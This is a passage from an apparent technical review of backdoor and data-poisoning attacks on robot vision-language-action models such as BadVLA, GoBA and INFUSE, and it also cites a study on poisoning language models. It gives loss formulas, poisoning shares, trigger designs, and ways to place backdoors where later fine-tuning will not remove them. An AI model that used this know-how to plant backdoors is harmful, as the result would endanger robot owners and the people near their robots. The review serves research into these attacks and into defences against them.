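*ATAAT* (Chen, Long and colleagues, 2026) also uses "black-box" for data poisoning. It describes a "black-box" backdoor method for an attacker who can only alter training data and a "white-box" method for one who can modify the model's parameters. The black-box attacker prepares the poisoned images by looking inside a public model that stands in for the victim model.

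Neither "white-box" nor "black-box" describes GoBA well. Its attacker can't see the weights, so the attack isn't white-box in the ordinary sense. A black-box attacker sends inputs and observes outputs, but GoBA's attacker doesn't need to query anything. It does need to write part of the training set, which ordinary black-box access never includes. A longer but clearer description is that the attacker can add training data but cannot see the model or control its training.

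Other descriptions of access are used just as inconsistently. Li and colleagues use "training-as-a-service" for a case in which the attacker is a customer who sends poisoned demonstrations to a fine-tuning service. Chen and colleagues apply the phrase to BadVLA, whose attacker needs full control over the optimisation, as the service provider would have. Zhou and colleagues write that TrojanRobot requires full access to the model's architecture and parameters, although its threat model is an attacker who knows nothing about the existing modules' weights and can't modify them.

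### How much of the pattern comes from the coding

The split in the table is clean largely because of how the reviewers defined white-box access. Their definition includes training pipelines, and nearly every attack on a model under development involves its training pipeline in some way, so few development-stage attacks could have received any other label.

The difference in access seems to follow from the choice of stage, and the contextual backdoor is the clearest example. Gong and colleagues discuss it together with GoBA as data poisoning, since both attackers slip bad examples into material that a model will learn from or imitate. They label the contextual backdoor deployment-stage and black-box, but GoBA development-stage and white-box, even though the attackers have similar powers.

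The reviewers' own text allows a rough correction. It attributes three of the seven development-stage attacks to poisoned data: GoBA, the State Backdoor (triggered by the arm's starting position) and SilentDrift (which exploits action chunks). In the other four, BadVLA, INFUSE, BALD and BEAT, the attacker controls the fine-tuning process, its objective or the released checkpoint. GoBA clearly isn't white-box. If the State Backdoor and SilentDrift also need only the data, four of the seven development-stage attacks remain white-box, compared with four of the sixteen at deployment.

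The remaining difference is not convincing. If the corrected labels were shuffled at random among the 23 attacks, the seven development-stage attacks would include at least four white-box ones about one time in six. With the original labels, all seven would be white-box about one time in 740. Gong and colleagues chose representative studies rather than sampling at random, so neither figure should be given much weight, but comparing them shows how much of the pattern depends on three labels.

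The reviewers' privacy entries include two development-stage risks with black-box access, so their coding allows the combination. Both are membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a particular example was in a model's training data. The reviewers seem to have chosen "development" because that is when the model is trained on the private data. But the attacker queries a model that has already been trained, so neither entry involves an outsider interfering with development.

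A more durable difference is that all seven development-stage attacks require the attacker to write something, whether data, weights or a training objective, while a white-box attacker at deployment may only need to read. For example, an attacker can compute an adversarial patch from a model's weights without changing them. "White-box" therefore refers to quite different powers in the two rows of the table.

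A white-box attack on a robot can be easier to carry out than a black-box one, which reverses the usual ranking. If a robot runs a published checkpoint unchanged, anyone can read its weights, so a white-box patch attack requires downloading the checkpoint and getting the patch into the robot's view. A data-poisoning attack described as black-box requires the victim to train on the attacker's recordings, which may be much harder to arrange.

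The deployment labels leave out other requirements. The two attacks labelled "none" are CHAI, which puts misleading signs in the scene, and PI3D, which works out where to place objects bearing text. Both still require the attacker to get something in front of the robot's camera, which the scale doesn't record. Some black-box attacks, such as transfer attacks, start with white-box work on a different model. RoboPAIR, which manipulates a robot's LLM planner through the instructions it receives, is labelled only as black-box, although it was tested with three kinds of access.

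An attacker's level of access can greatly affect how well an attack works. Chen and colleagues adapted BadVLA for an attacker who could only poison data and tested it on LIBERO-Spatial. The robot carried out the attacker's chosen action in 13.1% of the cases where the trigger was present. This is not an entirely fair test, since BadVLA was designed to make robots fail, not to make them do something specific. Still, the result suggests that an attack built for someone who controls the training may not work for someone who only supplies data.

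### Who has these powers at the end of 2026

Many robot models now have public weights. Physical Intelligence's *openpi* repository offers base checkpoints of its models $\pi_0$, $\pi_0$-FAST and $\pi_{0.5}$. (Li and colleagues list $\pi_{0.5}$ as closed, but the repository includes its checkpoint.) Xiaomi released a model in August, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources embodied-AI foundation model Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026).

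Public models can perform well. Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026) announced the release in November of a 27-billion-parameter model that predicts video and robot actions together. The model completed 46.2% of 1,200 trials on Nvidia's RoboLab-120 benchmark, compared with 28.0% for $\pi_{0.5}$. The licence allows commercial use, and the release includes code for full fine-tuning and LoRA.

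Other leading models are available only on their makers' terms. Gong and colleagues list Google's RT-2 and original Gemini Robotics as closed. Parada (2026) announced the latest Gemini Robotics model in November, in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. Physical Intelligence has moved in the same direction. TMTPost's *机器人领域的OpenAI，来了？*, a Chinese news article from October 2026, dates the company's $\pi_{0.7}$ to April, but openpi's list of models stops at $\pi_{0.5}$. The company offers its newest models through a paid hosted service, which is a kind of middle ground.

 

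That service is the Pi API, which the company opened as a beta in October. According to Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), customers upload their demonstrations, the company's computers fine-tune a model on them, and the robot then gets its actions from the hosted model over the network. Most of the customer applications that the company showed, in places including Japan, Switzerland and the United States, ran this way, and some had network problems.

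The arrangement splits the six powers between the customer, who supplies the data and sends the queries, and the company, which controls the training and holds the weights. A dishonest employee of the customer would be in much the same position as GoBA's attacker, and a dishonest employee of the company could be in the position of BadVLA's attacker. The robot's owner, who reaches the model only through the hosted service, has less access to it than many attackers in the research literature.

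With Praxis-1, an owner can keep nearly all these powers in-house. The model runs on hardware ranging from data-centre GPUs to a computer small enough to fit on the robot, though Runway also mentions a hosted version. In practice, models too large to fit on the robot will often have to be hosted.

Public weights don't fully reveal the model running on a particular robot. If the owner of the shop-window arm has fine-tuned a public checkpoint with LoRA and kept the result private, an attacker knows the original matrix $W_0$ in each layer but not the added $BA$. This access falls between black-box and white-box, but it isn't quite gray-box in Gong and colleagues' sense, because the attacker sees every parameter of the public checkpoint and none of the running model's internal signals. How useful the checkpoint is depends on how well attacks developed on it transfer to the fine-tuned model.

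Many institutions can also supply training data. Li and colleagues count about a million demonstrations from 21 institutions and 22 types of robot in Open X-Embodiment, the pool of training data used for OpenVLA. Octo, another public robot model, was trained on about 800,000 recordings from the same pool, so a bad contribution could affect more than one model. But the contributors are research institutions, so an outsider would need to get bad data through one of them or tamper with a copy of the dataset.

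Pretraining on web video may further increase the number of people who can contribute to a robot's training data. Runway reports that ordinary web video works as well as recordings of remotely operated robots for pretraining a robot policy. If other developers adopt this approach, anyone who posts videos could become a contributor. Runway's result doesn't show whether a few planted videos could change what a robot does.

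### Attacks outside the laboratory

There is little evidence of real attacks. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *SoK: Cybersecurity Assessment of Humanoid Ecosystem*, wrote that no major cyberattack on a humanoid robot had been publicly documented. Their statement is more than a year old and doesn't cover robot arms or vehicles. It also accompanies a review of academic papers from 2015 to 2024, and most incident reports probably wouldn't appear in such papers.

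Gong and colleagues, whose collection of papers runs to June 2026, report no poisoned robot foundation model found in use. The poisoned models in their tables all come from research. The evidence of weaknesses in real products is better. Gong and colleagues cite a 2019 internet scan that found robots whose control software was reachable from outside, often without authentication, so a stranger could have sent commands. Surve and colleagues cite security tests that found 114 problems across 15 robot platforms. These findings show that outsiders could have gained access, but not that anyone used it to harm a robot or alter its model.

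The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that none exists. Attackers may have had little reason to target robots while few ran on foundation models, but backdoors are also designed to stay hidden during ordinary tests. Gong and colleagues add that investigators often lack records of where a model came from, how its maker updated it and what the robot did before the accident. If the shop-window arm drops a cup once a month, its owner may be unable to tell a backdoor from an ordinary failure.

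## Poisoned training demonstrations

People who can only supply training data have the least power of anyone who could attack a robot foundation model during its development, but there are many of them. It therefore matters to a robot's owner whether bad demonstrations alone can plant a backdoor, and researchers have given conflicting answers.

### How imitation ties a trigger to an action

Suppose the owner of the shop-window arm fine-tunes a model on $N$ clean demonstrations of putting a cup in a box. An attacker has slipped in $M$ more, in which a toy duck stands on the table and the arm sets the cup down beside the box. The poisoned share is $\rho = M/(N+M)$. The owner minimises the ordinary behaviour-cloning loss, but on this mixture the loss has two parts (assuming demonstrations of about equal length):

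$$L(\theta) = -(1-\rho)\,\mathbb{E}_{(o,\ell,a)\sim D_c}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o,\ell)\big] \;-\; \rho\,\mathbb{E}_{(o',\ell,a')\sim D_p}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a' \mid o',\ell)\big]$$

Here $D_c$ is the set of clean examples, $D_p$ is the set of poisoned examples, $o'$ is an image containing the duck, and $a'$ is the action the attacker wants. The owner's training run implants the backdoor, so the attacker runs no code on the owner's computer.

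For any one scene and instruction, the loss is lowest when the model gives each action the probability it has in the recordings of that scene. Let $q(o)$ be the attacker's share of the recordings that look like scene $o$. The ideal model is then

$$\pi^*(a \mid o,\ell) = \big(1-q(o)\big)\,p_c(a \mid o,\ell) + q(o)\,p_p(a \mid o,\ell)$$

where $p_c$ and $p_p$ describe what the clean and the poisoned demonstrations do. With the duck on the table, nearly every matching recording comes from the attacker, so $q$ is close to 1 and the model imitates the attacker. Without the duck, $q$ is close to 0 and the model does what the honest demonstrators did. The owner's tests therefore show nothing unusual unless they happen to include a duck.

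The overall share $\rho$ doesn't appear in this formula, so in principle a tiny share would be enough. In practice, training stops well short of the ideal. The duck changes only a small part of the image, and ignoring it raises the training loss by an amount proportional to $\rho$. The dispute is about how much this hinders the attacker.

### A baseline that broke the robot

*BadVLA* (2025) found that simple data poisoning made models fail even without the trigger. It compared this poisoning with its own attack, which assumes the attacker controls the training run. The poisoned data included some images with a fixed visual trigger, each paired with a random action. OpenVLA variants trained on this mixture succeeded in 0% of LIBERO trials, with or without the trigger, across three kinds of trigger and all four task groups. Unpoisoned models succeeded in at least 95% of trials without the trigger.

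*BadVLA* reports an attack success rate of 0% for this baseline, although the robot failed every time the trigger was present. The paper's formula, which FlipVLA also uses, gives an attack a score of zero if the model also fails without the trigger. This is sensible because an owner would never deploy a robot that can't do anything.

The random actions are one likely cause of the collapse, because they give the model nothing consistent to learn. *State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared training on random actions with training on a consistent wrong action, using a real arm running SmolVLA, a small VLA. With random actions, the robot succeeded in 69–79% of trials without the trigger and failed in 68–76% of trials with it. With the consistent wrong action, the figures were 90–92% and 89–92%, respectively.

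Random labels therefore do harm, but in that experiment they did not come close to destroying the model. A result of exactly zero in all twelve combinations looks more like a failed training run than a measurement of what poisoned data can do. The main text of *BadVLA* doesn't give the share of poisoned data, which makes the result harder to interpret.

### Why later results differ

Later papers report much more success. Zhou and colleagues built GoBA from complete demonstrations that people recorded with an ordinary object in the scene. Chen and colleagues blamed the earlier failures on conflicting gradients and designed their method, ATAAT, to avoid the conflict. The attack in *DropVLA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025, first released as TabVLA) was meant only to make the gripper open. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported redirecting whole tasks after poisoning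 1% of the demonstrations. The figures below come from LIBERO, except those of Guo and colleagues, which come from a real arm.

| Study and victim | Share poisoned | Success without trigger | Attack success, and what counts as success | Powers beyond supplying data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, OpenVLA | 10% | 58.9–92.9% | 53.0–63.1%; robot completes the attacker's task | None over the model |
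| Zhou and colleagues, $\pi_0$ | 10% | 87.3–99.1% | 95.1–98.1%; same | None over the model |
| Chen and colleagues, OpenVLA | 5% | 88.8–90.1% | 83.5–85.9%; robot carries out the attacker's action | A public image encoder similar to the victim's |
| Xu and colleagues, OpenVLA-OFT | 0.31% | 99.2% of the clean model's rate | 98.7%; gripper opens within 0.05 seconds | Labels that suit the victim's action chunks |
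| Huang and colleagues, four VLAs | 1% | 72.2–93.2% | 75.3–80.3%; robot completes the attacker's task | Reading the weights and controlling the training |
| Guo and colleagues, five models | 10% | 78.6–97.1% | 89.5–98.3%; robot fails its task | A substitute model, and setting the arm's position later |

The GoBA results are the clearest evidence that poisoned data alone can be enough to plant a backdoor. In each poisoned demonstration, the arm picks up the trigger object and puts it in a fixed place, while the instruction still asks for the original task. The nominal 10% poisoning rate, rounded down, gives five poisoned demonstrations per task alongside 50 clean ones. Without the trigger, neither model's success rate fell more than 0.3 percentage points below its published rate. OpenVLA's was up to 5.2 points higher, probably because training runs vary.

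When the object was in view, both models abandoned the original task in at least 97.5% of trials. OpenVLA had more trouble finishing the attacker's task, and often grasped at the object without delivering it. The completion rate fell to 25.6% when Zhou and colleagues used a knife, the hardest of their objects to pick up, so a targeted backdoor is still limited by the skill the robot gained in training.

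The threat model omits some of what even this attacker needs. The poisoned recordings show the victim's own tasks, in the same simulated scenes and with the same instructions, so an outsider would have to know roughly what the robot's owner will ask it to do and have a similar set-up for recording.

Chen and colleagues nevertheless argue that ordinary training resists poisoned examples. Two nearly identical images, one with the trigger and one without, demand very different actions, so the updates they call for may partly cancel. With $g_c$ and $g_p$ as the gradients of the clean and poisoned parts of the loss, they measure the conflict as

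$$\cos(g_c, g_p) = \frac{g_c \cdot g_p}{\lVert g_c\rVert\,\lVert g_p\rVert}$$

A value of $-1$ means that the two parts pull the weights in opposite directions, and 0 means that neither disturbs the other. The value stayed around $-0.4$ for a version of BadVLA adapted to data poisoning, and near 0 for ATAAT. To keep the value near 0, an attacker using ATAAT computes barely visible changes to the poisoned images with a public image encoder. Without those changes, attack success on LIBERO-10 fell from 84.7% to 3.2%.

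The method implicitly requires more than access to data, because its success depends on which encoder the attacker chooses. Attack success on LIBERO-Spatial was 83.5% with CLIP and 81.4% with SigLIP, both trained on images paired with text, but 22.7% and 14.2% with two encoders trained only on images. SigLIP is also one of the two encoders inside OpenVLA, so the SigLIP test used part of the victim model. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim could easily choose an ineffective encoder, although most candidate victims today probably use CLIP-type encoders.

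Gradient conflict seems to occur. Huang and colleagues also found that the two gradients conflicted 68% of the time under ordinary fine-tuning, though only mildly on average (a cosine of $-0.10$). But conflict can't be a general barrier, because GoBA works without changing the pixels.

Conflicting gradients don't fully explain the collapses in clean success. ATAAT without its pixel changes kept 88.1% clean success, whereas a simple visible-patch attack in the same paper left about 5% on two other task groups. The full attack's 89.4% clean success on LIBERO-10 is also puzzling, because fine-tuned OpenVLA normally reaches only 53.7% there. Conflicting gradients probably make poisoning less efficient, but it is uncertain by how much.

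### What 1% can and cannot do

The headline result of Huang and colleagues assumes an attacker with the powers of a dishonest training provider, rather than one who can only alter the data. They replaced five of 500 demonstrations, but they also used the victim model's weights to tune the trigger object's appearance, size and position. They then ran the fine-tuning themselves, using clean and poisoned examples to update separate LoRA adapters, which they merged into one ordinary-looking model.

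In their ablations on OpenVLA-OFT in LIBERO-Spatial, controlling training with an untuned trigger gave 20.4% target success. Tuning the trigger and using a single shared adapter raised this to 68.8%, and the full method reached 86.4%. Most of the gain therefore came from fitting the trigger to the victim's weights, which anyone can read if the victim starts from a public checkpoint. An attacker who supplies data and can read such a checkpoint might do considerably better than GoBA, but the experiment doesn't settle this because its attacker also controlled training.

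A re-run of GoBA with 1% poisoned data comes closer to testing what data alone can do. The robot completed the attacker's task in only 7.7–17.2% of triggered trials, averaged over the task groups for each of the four models. It nearly always approached the trigger object, then failed at a later stage such as releasing or placing it.

Five poisoned demonstrations were usually too few to make the robot perform a different task, but they were enough to disrupt its original one. With the trigger object in view, the poisoned OpenVLA-OFT failed its original task in 79.5% of trials, compared with 5.8% for the clean model. For $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$, the failure rates were about 73–74%, compared with 6–9% for the clean models.

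The comparison may be a little unfair to GoBA because, for OpenVLA-OFT, Huang and colleagues trained GoBA from base weights but started their own method from a model that had already learned the clean tasks. GoBA's clean success rate on the long tasks was only 58.2%, compared with a published 94.5%, so some of its failures may come from less complete training.

A less ambitious attack needs even less data. Xu and colleagues poisoned 0.31% of 432 episodes, which is one or two recordings, and the gripper opened almost every time the trigger appeared. The attacker has to change only one of the seven numbers in an action, and only briefly, so the arm has little time to drift off course. At the shop window, the attacker would make the robot drop the cup in mid-air rather than carry it to a chosen customer.

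Xu and colleagues assume the attacker has no access to the victim's training code or settings, but two choices in their experiment favoured the attack. The stretch of altered labels was eight steps long, the same length as the victim's action chunks. They also switched off image augmentation, the random cropping and recolouring that developers often apply to training images. Either choice could matter when the trigger occupies a fixed place in the image.

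### Results on real arms

Physical tests are fewer and less consistent. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$ for a small arm on two poisoned and 200 clean demonstrations for each of four tasks. In 80 trials with the trigger, the robot completed the attacker's task in 46 and failed its original task in 72. Without the trigger, it succeeded in 48 of 80 trials, nearly the same as the clean model's 50. This is good evidence that an attacker with full control of the training can hijack a real arm using only a few poisoned demonstrations.

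Xu and colleagues report a lower success rate for an attacker who supplies only data. They poisoned 4% of the episodes for a Franka arm running $\pi_0$-FAST, with a small physical object as the trigger, and the attack succeeded in 20% of 200 trials. They suspect the rate was low because the object's position in the image shifted too much as the robot moved. Chen and colleagues show photographs of a physical robot responding to several triggers but give no success counts in their main text. Zhou and colleagues tested GoBA only in simulation.

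Guo and colleagues report by far the highest physical attack success rates, using a low-cost SO-101 arm with 100 demonstrations per task. However, they count every triggered trial in which the task fails as a successful attack, and some policies failed nearly 20% of the time with no attack. Their results table also omits how often an unpoisoned model fails from the trigger position, which would be a useful control because an arm that starts somewhere unfamiliar may fail for that reason alone.

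In the paper's simulated tests on the long LIBERO tasks, one poisoned policy failed in 51.7% of clean trials, but its attack success rate was 45.7%. Under the paper's definition of attack success, this means the robot failed less often with the trigger than without it. Either the trigger had no effect on these tasks or the paper calculated the figures with a different formula.

### What each trigger demands later

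An object used as a trigger has to be in the camera's view, where any visitor to the shop could put it. Zhou and colleagues found that the object's size hardly affected the attack's success if the size was the same in training and testing, but a model trained on one size usually didn't respond to another. Adding two more copies of the object cut the rate at which OpenVLA completed the attacker's task from 62.3% to 27.2%.

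A trigger's position can matter more than its appearance. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, the trigger was a coloured mark drawn at a fixed place on the camera image. Changing its shape, size or opacity made no difference, but moving it to the centre of the image reduced attack success from 99.5% to 0.5%. To keep a mark in the same place in the image while the camera moves, an attacker would need to access the camera feed or stick something to the lens.

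A phrase trigger requires no change to the scene, but someone has to include the phrase in the instruction. The owner could do this if the phrase is common enough. Phrase triggers were unreliable when Xu and colleagues poisoned few episodes. With 0.31% of episodes poisoned, the attack's average success rate over three training runs was 31%, with a standard deviation of 53 points, which is only possible if one run reached about 92% and the other two stayed near zero. An attacker who can't see the training run would be relying on chance. Phrase triggers also failed on a different group of LIBERO tasks, where they worked 0.7% of the time, while the visual trigger still worked 96% of the time.

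The State Backdoor is triggered by the arm's starting joint positions rather than by an object or a phrase, so someone must set the joints before the task begins. Guo and colleagues imagine a maintenance technician doing this and point out that placing a trigger object in a closed factory would also take an insider. That is reasonable for a factory, but a technician with physical access to the robot has many simpler ways to make it fail.

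The attacker uses a substitute model to search for a suitable trigger position, and the choice of substitute changed attack success by little more than one point. It is less clear how the trigger reaches every victim model, because the original OpenVLA receives no joint readings. Either Guo and colleagues adapted OpenVLA or it recognised the position from the camera image.

### Share or absolute number

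If an attack needs to poison a fixed share of the training data, large datasets offer some protection. Poisoning one per cent of 500 fine-tuning demonstrations takes five recordings, which a person could make in a few minutes. Poisoning one per cent of a million pooled episodes takes 10,000 recordings, or 167 hours at a minute each, and somebody might notice such a large contribution. If an attack needs only a fixed number of poisoned demonstrations, five in a million could be as dangerous as five in 500, and every new contributor adds risk.

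The best evidence on how many poisoned samples an attack needs comes from language models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted documents in the training data that taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred documents failed, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

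The pattern also held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, and the amount of clean data had little effect.

Earlier studies on images found mixed results. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) kept the poisoned share at 1% while the training set grew from 500 images to 50,000, and some attacks became stronger while others weakened. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) fixed the number of poisoned samples and varied the amount of clean data, as the language-model study later did. Attack success stayed almost constant, except with 75 poisoned samples among more than a million.

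No published robot study appears to have held the number of poisoned demonstrations fixed while increasing the amount of clean data. Zhou and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both tested several shares of poisoned demonstrations, but they kept the size of the clean dataset constant. The number of poisoned demonstrations therefore fell with the share, so the effects of the two can't be separated in their results.

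There is a specific reason to be careful about carrying the language result over. Souly and colleagues trained for a single pass in their fine-tuning runs, and in pretraining they lengthened training along with the data. The model therefore saw each poisoned example just as often when there was more clean data. Robot developers often fix the number of updates instead. With $S$ updates of $B$ examples each, the expected number of poisoned examples the model sees is

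$$E = S\,B\,\frac{M}{N+M}$$

Huang and colleagues re-ran GoBA on OpenVLA-OFT with 50,000 updates of eight examples each, or 400,000 examples in all. At a 1% poisoning share, about 4,000 of those are poisoned. If the clean data grew a thousandfold and the training schedule stayed the same, the model would see about four poisoned examples. The poisoned share would then matter a great deal, simply because the model would rarely see a poisoned example.

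The number of poisoned demonstrations an attacker needs may also depend on whether the unwanted behaviour is the same movement in every task or a whole task the robot must learn. When Zhou and colleagues cut the poisoned share to 1%, only half the tasks contained a poisoned demonstration, and the robot pursued the attacker's goal only in those tasks. In a pool covering thousands of tasks, five poisoned demonstrations might affect only five. In the gripper attack of Xu and colleagues, by contrast, one or two poisoned episodes affected all ten tasks.

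A direct test would need few resources. LIBERO has 6,500 demonstrations across 130 tasks, so adding clean demonstrations could lower the share of five poisoned ones from 1% of the training set to less than 0.1%. Running the experiment once with a fixed number of passes over the data and once with a fixed number of updates would show how much of the effect comes from the training schedule.

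## Altered model weights and whether they survive fine-tuning

An attacker who controls the training run, or who publishes the checkpoint that others download, can choose the loss, test the result and keep training until the backdoor works, without relying on someone else's training to link the trigger to an action. But many users fine-tune a downloaded model on their own clean demonstrations before they put it on a robot, and this may change the weights that hold the backdoor. Two papers that tested the same attack reached sharply different conclusions about whether the backdoor survives fine-tuning.

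### BadVLA's two phases

In *BadVLA*, the attacker is a dishonest outside company that an owner pays to train a VLA. The company has the pretrained weights and can change the training data, loss and training procedure, but it can't alter the architecture or interfere with the robot afterwards. The attack treats the VLA as three parts in sequence. A perception module turns the camera image into features (numbers that describe it), a backbone combines them with the instruction, and an action module outputs the movement.

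The first phase trains only the perception module. Let $x_i$ be an ordinary input, $A(x_i)$ the same input with the trigger added, $f_\theta$ the features from the module in training and $f_0$ the features from a frozen copy of the original. The loss is

$$L_1 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert f_\theta(x_i)-f_0(x_i)\rVert^2 \;-\; \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert f_\theta(A(x_i))-f_\theta(x_i)\rVert^2$$

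The left term keeps the features of ordinary images close to the original ones. The right term pushes the features of triggered images away from them, and $\alpha$ balances the two terms. Before this phase, the trigger barely changed the features, and those with and without it had a cosine similarity of 0.98. Afterwards, the similarity was 0.21.

The second phase freezes the perception module and trains the backbone and action module on clean demonstrations with the ordinary behaviour-cloning loss. This restores the robot's skill, which the first phase destroys by disturbing even the ordinary features. Without the second phase, the robot failed every task, with or without the trigger.

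Neither phase teaches the robot what to do when the trigger appears. The loss in the first phase measures only how far the triggered features move, regardless of direction, and the second phase trains the action module only on clean features. When the trigger appears, the action module receives features unlike any it trained on, and its output is close to arbitrary. In *BadVLA*'s plots of the arm's path, the arm starts normally, drifts and then misses its grasp, as one would expect when errors grow under closed-loop control.

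The BadVLA paper includes a malicious action in its formal statement of the attack, but neither training phase has a loss term for it, and the paper leaves targeted attacks to future work. At the shop window, BadVLA could stop the arm from putting the cup in the box but couldn't make it hand the cup to someone.

### What the attack success rate counts

*BadVLA* uses the same formula as FlipVLA. It multiplies the share of the original model's success that is lost when the trigger is present by the share that remains in clean scenes, up to a maximum of 100%. On LIBERO-Long, with a block of pixels as the trigger, the backdoored model succeeded in 95.0% of clean trials and in none with the trigger. The original model succeeded in 96.7% of both. The attack success rate is therefore

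$$\left(1-\frac{0}{96.7}\right)\cdot\frac{95.0}{96.7} = 0.982$$

or 98.2%. The trigger stopped the robot every time, and the missing 1.8 points are a penalty for the slight loss of clean success. Later tables in the paper give the same model 100%, because the baseline there is 95.0%. Nearly all the paper's LIBERO success rates are multiples of 1/60, so each probably comes from 60 trials, and the two baselines would then differ by a single trial.

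More seriously, the formula can give a positive score to an attack that has no backdoor. Suppose the trigger has no effect, but the attacker's training has cut the robot's success to a fraction $u$ of the original, with and without the trigger. The formula then gives $(1-u)u$, which reaches 25%, out of a possible 100%, when $u$ is one half.

Huang and colleagues re-tested BadVLA in their 1% poisoning experiments and measured how often the robot failed its task with the trigger in view. The average failure rate ranged from 66.7% for $\pi_{0.5}$ to 91.2% for the original OpenVLA, which failed 32.3% of the time even without a backdoor. These effects are large but less complete than those in the original BadVLA paper, which the small poisoning budget may partly explain.

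### Before distribution or during fine-tuning

In BadVLA, the attacker is a dishonest company that does the model's final training. The owner then puts the model straight onto a robot, so the backdoor doesn't have to survive further fine-tuning. An attacker who publishes a base checkpoint may reach many more robots, but no longer controls the model, and each user may train it further. The same method could therefore produce very different results for the two attackers.

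One reason to expect some backdoors to survive a user's fine-tuning is that the user's demonstrations don't contain the trigger, so the loss never penalises what the robot does when the trigger appears. Fine-tuning can damage the backdoor only by accident, when it changes weights that the backdoor shares with ordinary behaviour. Chen and colleagues make a related argument for the version of ATAAT in which the attacker can modify parameters. This version places the backdoor in previously dormant parameters, which they expect clean fine-tuning to update very little. Only experiments can show how much accidental damage fine-tuning does.

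### Two fine-tuning tests of BadVLA

*BadVLA* reports that its backdoor survives fine-tuning. The researchers backdoored models on one group of LIBERO tasks, then fine-tuned them on clean demonstrations for another group. Across the twelve combinations, clean success on the new tasks rose from zero to between 70% and 100%. The attack success rate ranged from 71.2% to 100% and averaged about 93%. The paper concludes that the backdoor lies in deeper features that new training doesn't overwrite.

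In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), who are not the GoBA team, found that fine-tuning on clean data removed most of BadVLA's effect. Their attacker controls the base model before distribution but can't influence what users do with it. They implanted backdoors while training on LIBERO-90, a separate set of 90 tasks, and then fine-tuned the models on clean demonstrations for the four usual task groups, as a user might. After fine-tuning, the attack success rate averaged 31.7% for BadVLA and 95.3% for their own method, INFUSE.

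They repeated the comparison on $\pi_{0.5}$, on SpatialVLA (a public 4-billion-parameter VLA) in SimplerEnv, and on a real Franka arm. All the figures below are averages over tasks, measured after the users' fine-tuning. Success rates are how often the robot completed its proper task.

| Test | BadVLA: success without and with trigger | BadVLA: ASR | INFUSE: success without and with trigger | INFUSE: ASR |
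|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA on LIBERO | 87.1%, 62.2% | 31.7% | 95.0%, 3.1% | 95.3% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ on LIBERO | 88.5%, 48.6% | 45.2% | 90.7%, 8.2% | 85.9% |
| SpatialVLA in SimplerEnv | 41.3%, 21.9% | 39.4% | 40.8%, 0.7% | 91.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT on a real arm | 28.0%, 19.0% | 36.6% | 28.3%, 5.3% | 79.8% |

Even 31.7% may overstate how much of BadVLA's effect remained. On LIBERO-Goal, BadVLA scored 22.9%, although the trigger lowered the robot's success rate only from 75.5% to 67.8%. The score is calculated relative to the unaltered model, which succeeded in 95.5% of trials, so a trigger with no effect would still have scored 16.6%.

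The most likely explanation for the disagreement is that different parts of the model could change in the two tests. The backdoor survives BadVLA's second phase, a long round of clean fine-tuning, because the attacker has frozen the module that contains it. *BadVLA* doesn't say whether that module stayed frozen in the later test, but its results suggest that it did. Each of the twelve attack success rates matches what the formula gives when the robot never succeeds with the trigger in view. For example, the 71.2% is a clean success rate of 70.0% divided by a baseline of 98.3%. The backdoor showed no weakening in any of the twelve training runs, so it was probably in weights that the training didn't change.

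A user who downloads a checkpoint has no reason to protect that module, so Zhou and colleagues object that BadVLA depends on an attacker who can influence the user's fine-tuning. Their figures are more relevant to someone who adapts a public base model. For an owner who has outsourced the final training, the more relevant result is BadVLA's near-total success before any retraining.

This explanation is incomplete. In OpenVLA, BadVLA alters the vision projector, a small component that passes image features to the language model. But in the measurements behind INFUSE, the projector is among the parts that ordinary fine-tuning barely changes, so leaving it unfrozen shouldn't matter much. Perhaps a small change there is enough to bring the triggered features back into the normal range. Repeating BadVLA's test with the perception module frozen and then unfrozen would be an easy way to check.

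### Where INFUSE puts the backdoor

In INFUSE, the attacker first fine-tunes a clean copy of the base model on several tasks to see which modules change. Zhou and colleagues combined three measures for each module: the average change in its weights, the same change with more emphasis on weights that strongly affect the loss, and the change in the module's output. The vision encoder, vision projector and language model changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the module that outputs actions and the one that reads the arm's joint positions.

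The attacker then trains only the stable modules, on a mix of clean demonstrations and ones in which a trigger object is present and the arm does something wrong. This puts the backdoor in weights that the user's fine-tuning is unlikely to change much.

An ablation supports the idea. Applying the same kind of poisoned training to all the weights gave an average attack success rate of 42.2% after clean fine-tuning. Training only the parts that change most gave 10.8%, and on one task group the robot did slightly better with the trigger than without it. Training that can alter any weight presumably stores some of the backdoor in weights that the user's fine-tuning later overwrites.

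Location probably doesn't fully explain the difference, though, because BadVLA also alters a stable module. What the attacks teach may also matter. INFUSE trains the language model to respond to the trigger with particular actions, while BadVLA shifts the features and relies on the rest of the model to mishandle them. A user's fine-tuning could teach the model to handle the shifted features more easily than it could erase a learned response.

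Zhou and colleagues chose INFUSE's stable modules from fine-tuning runs on the same four LIBERO groups that they later used as the users' tasks, along with some real-arm recordings. This helped the attacker, who has no access to users' data under their threat model. It probably made little difference, since the choice was among a few large modules and an attacker could have made it from other tasks. Their claim that the backdoor survives arbitrary fine-tuning is harder to accept, because a user who trained the vision encoder and language model much harder than usual might still overwrite it.

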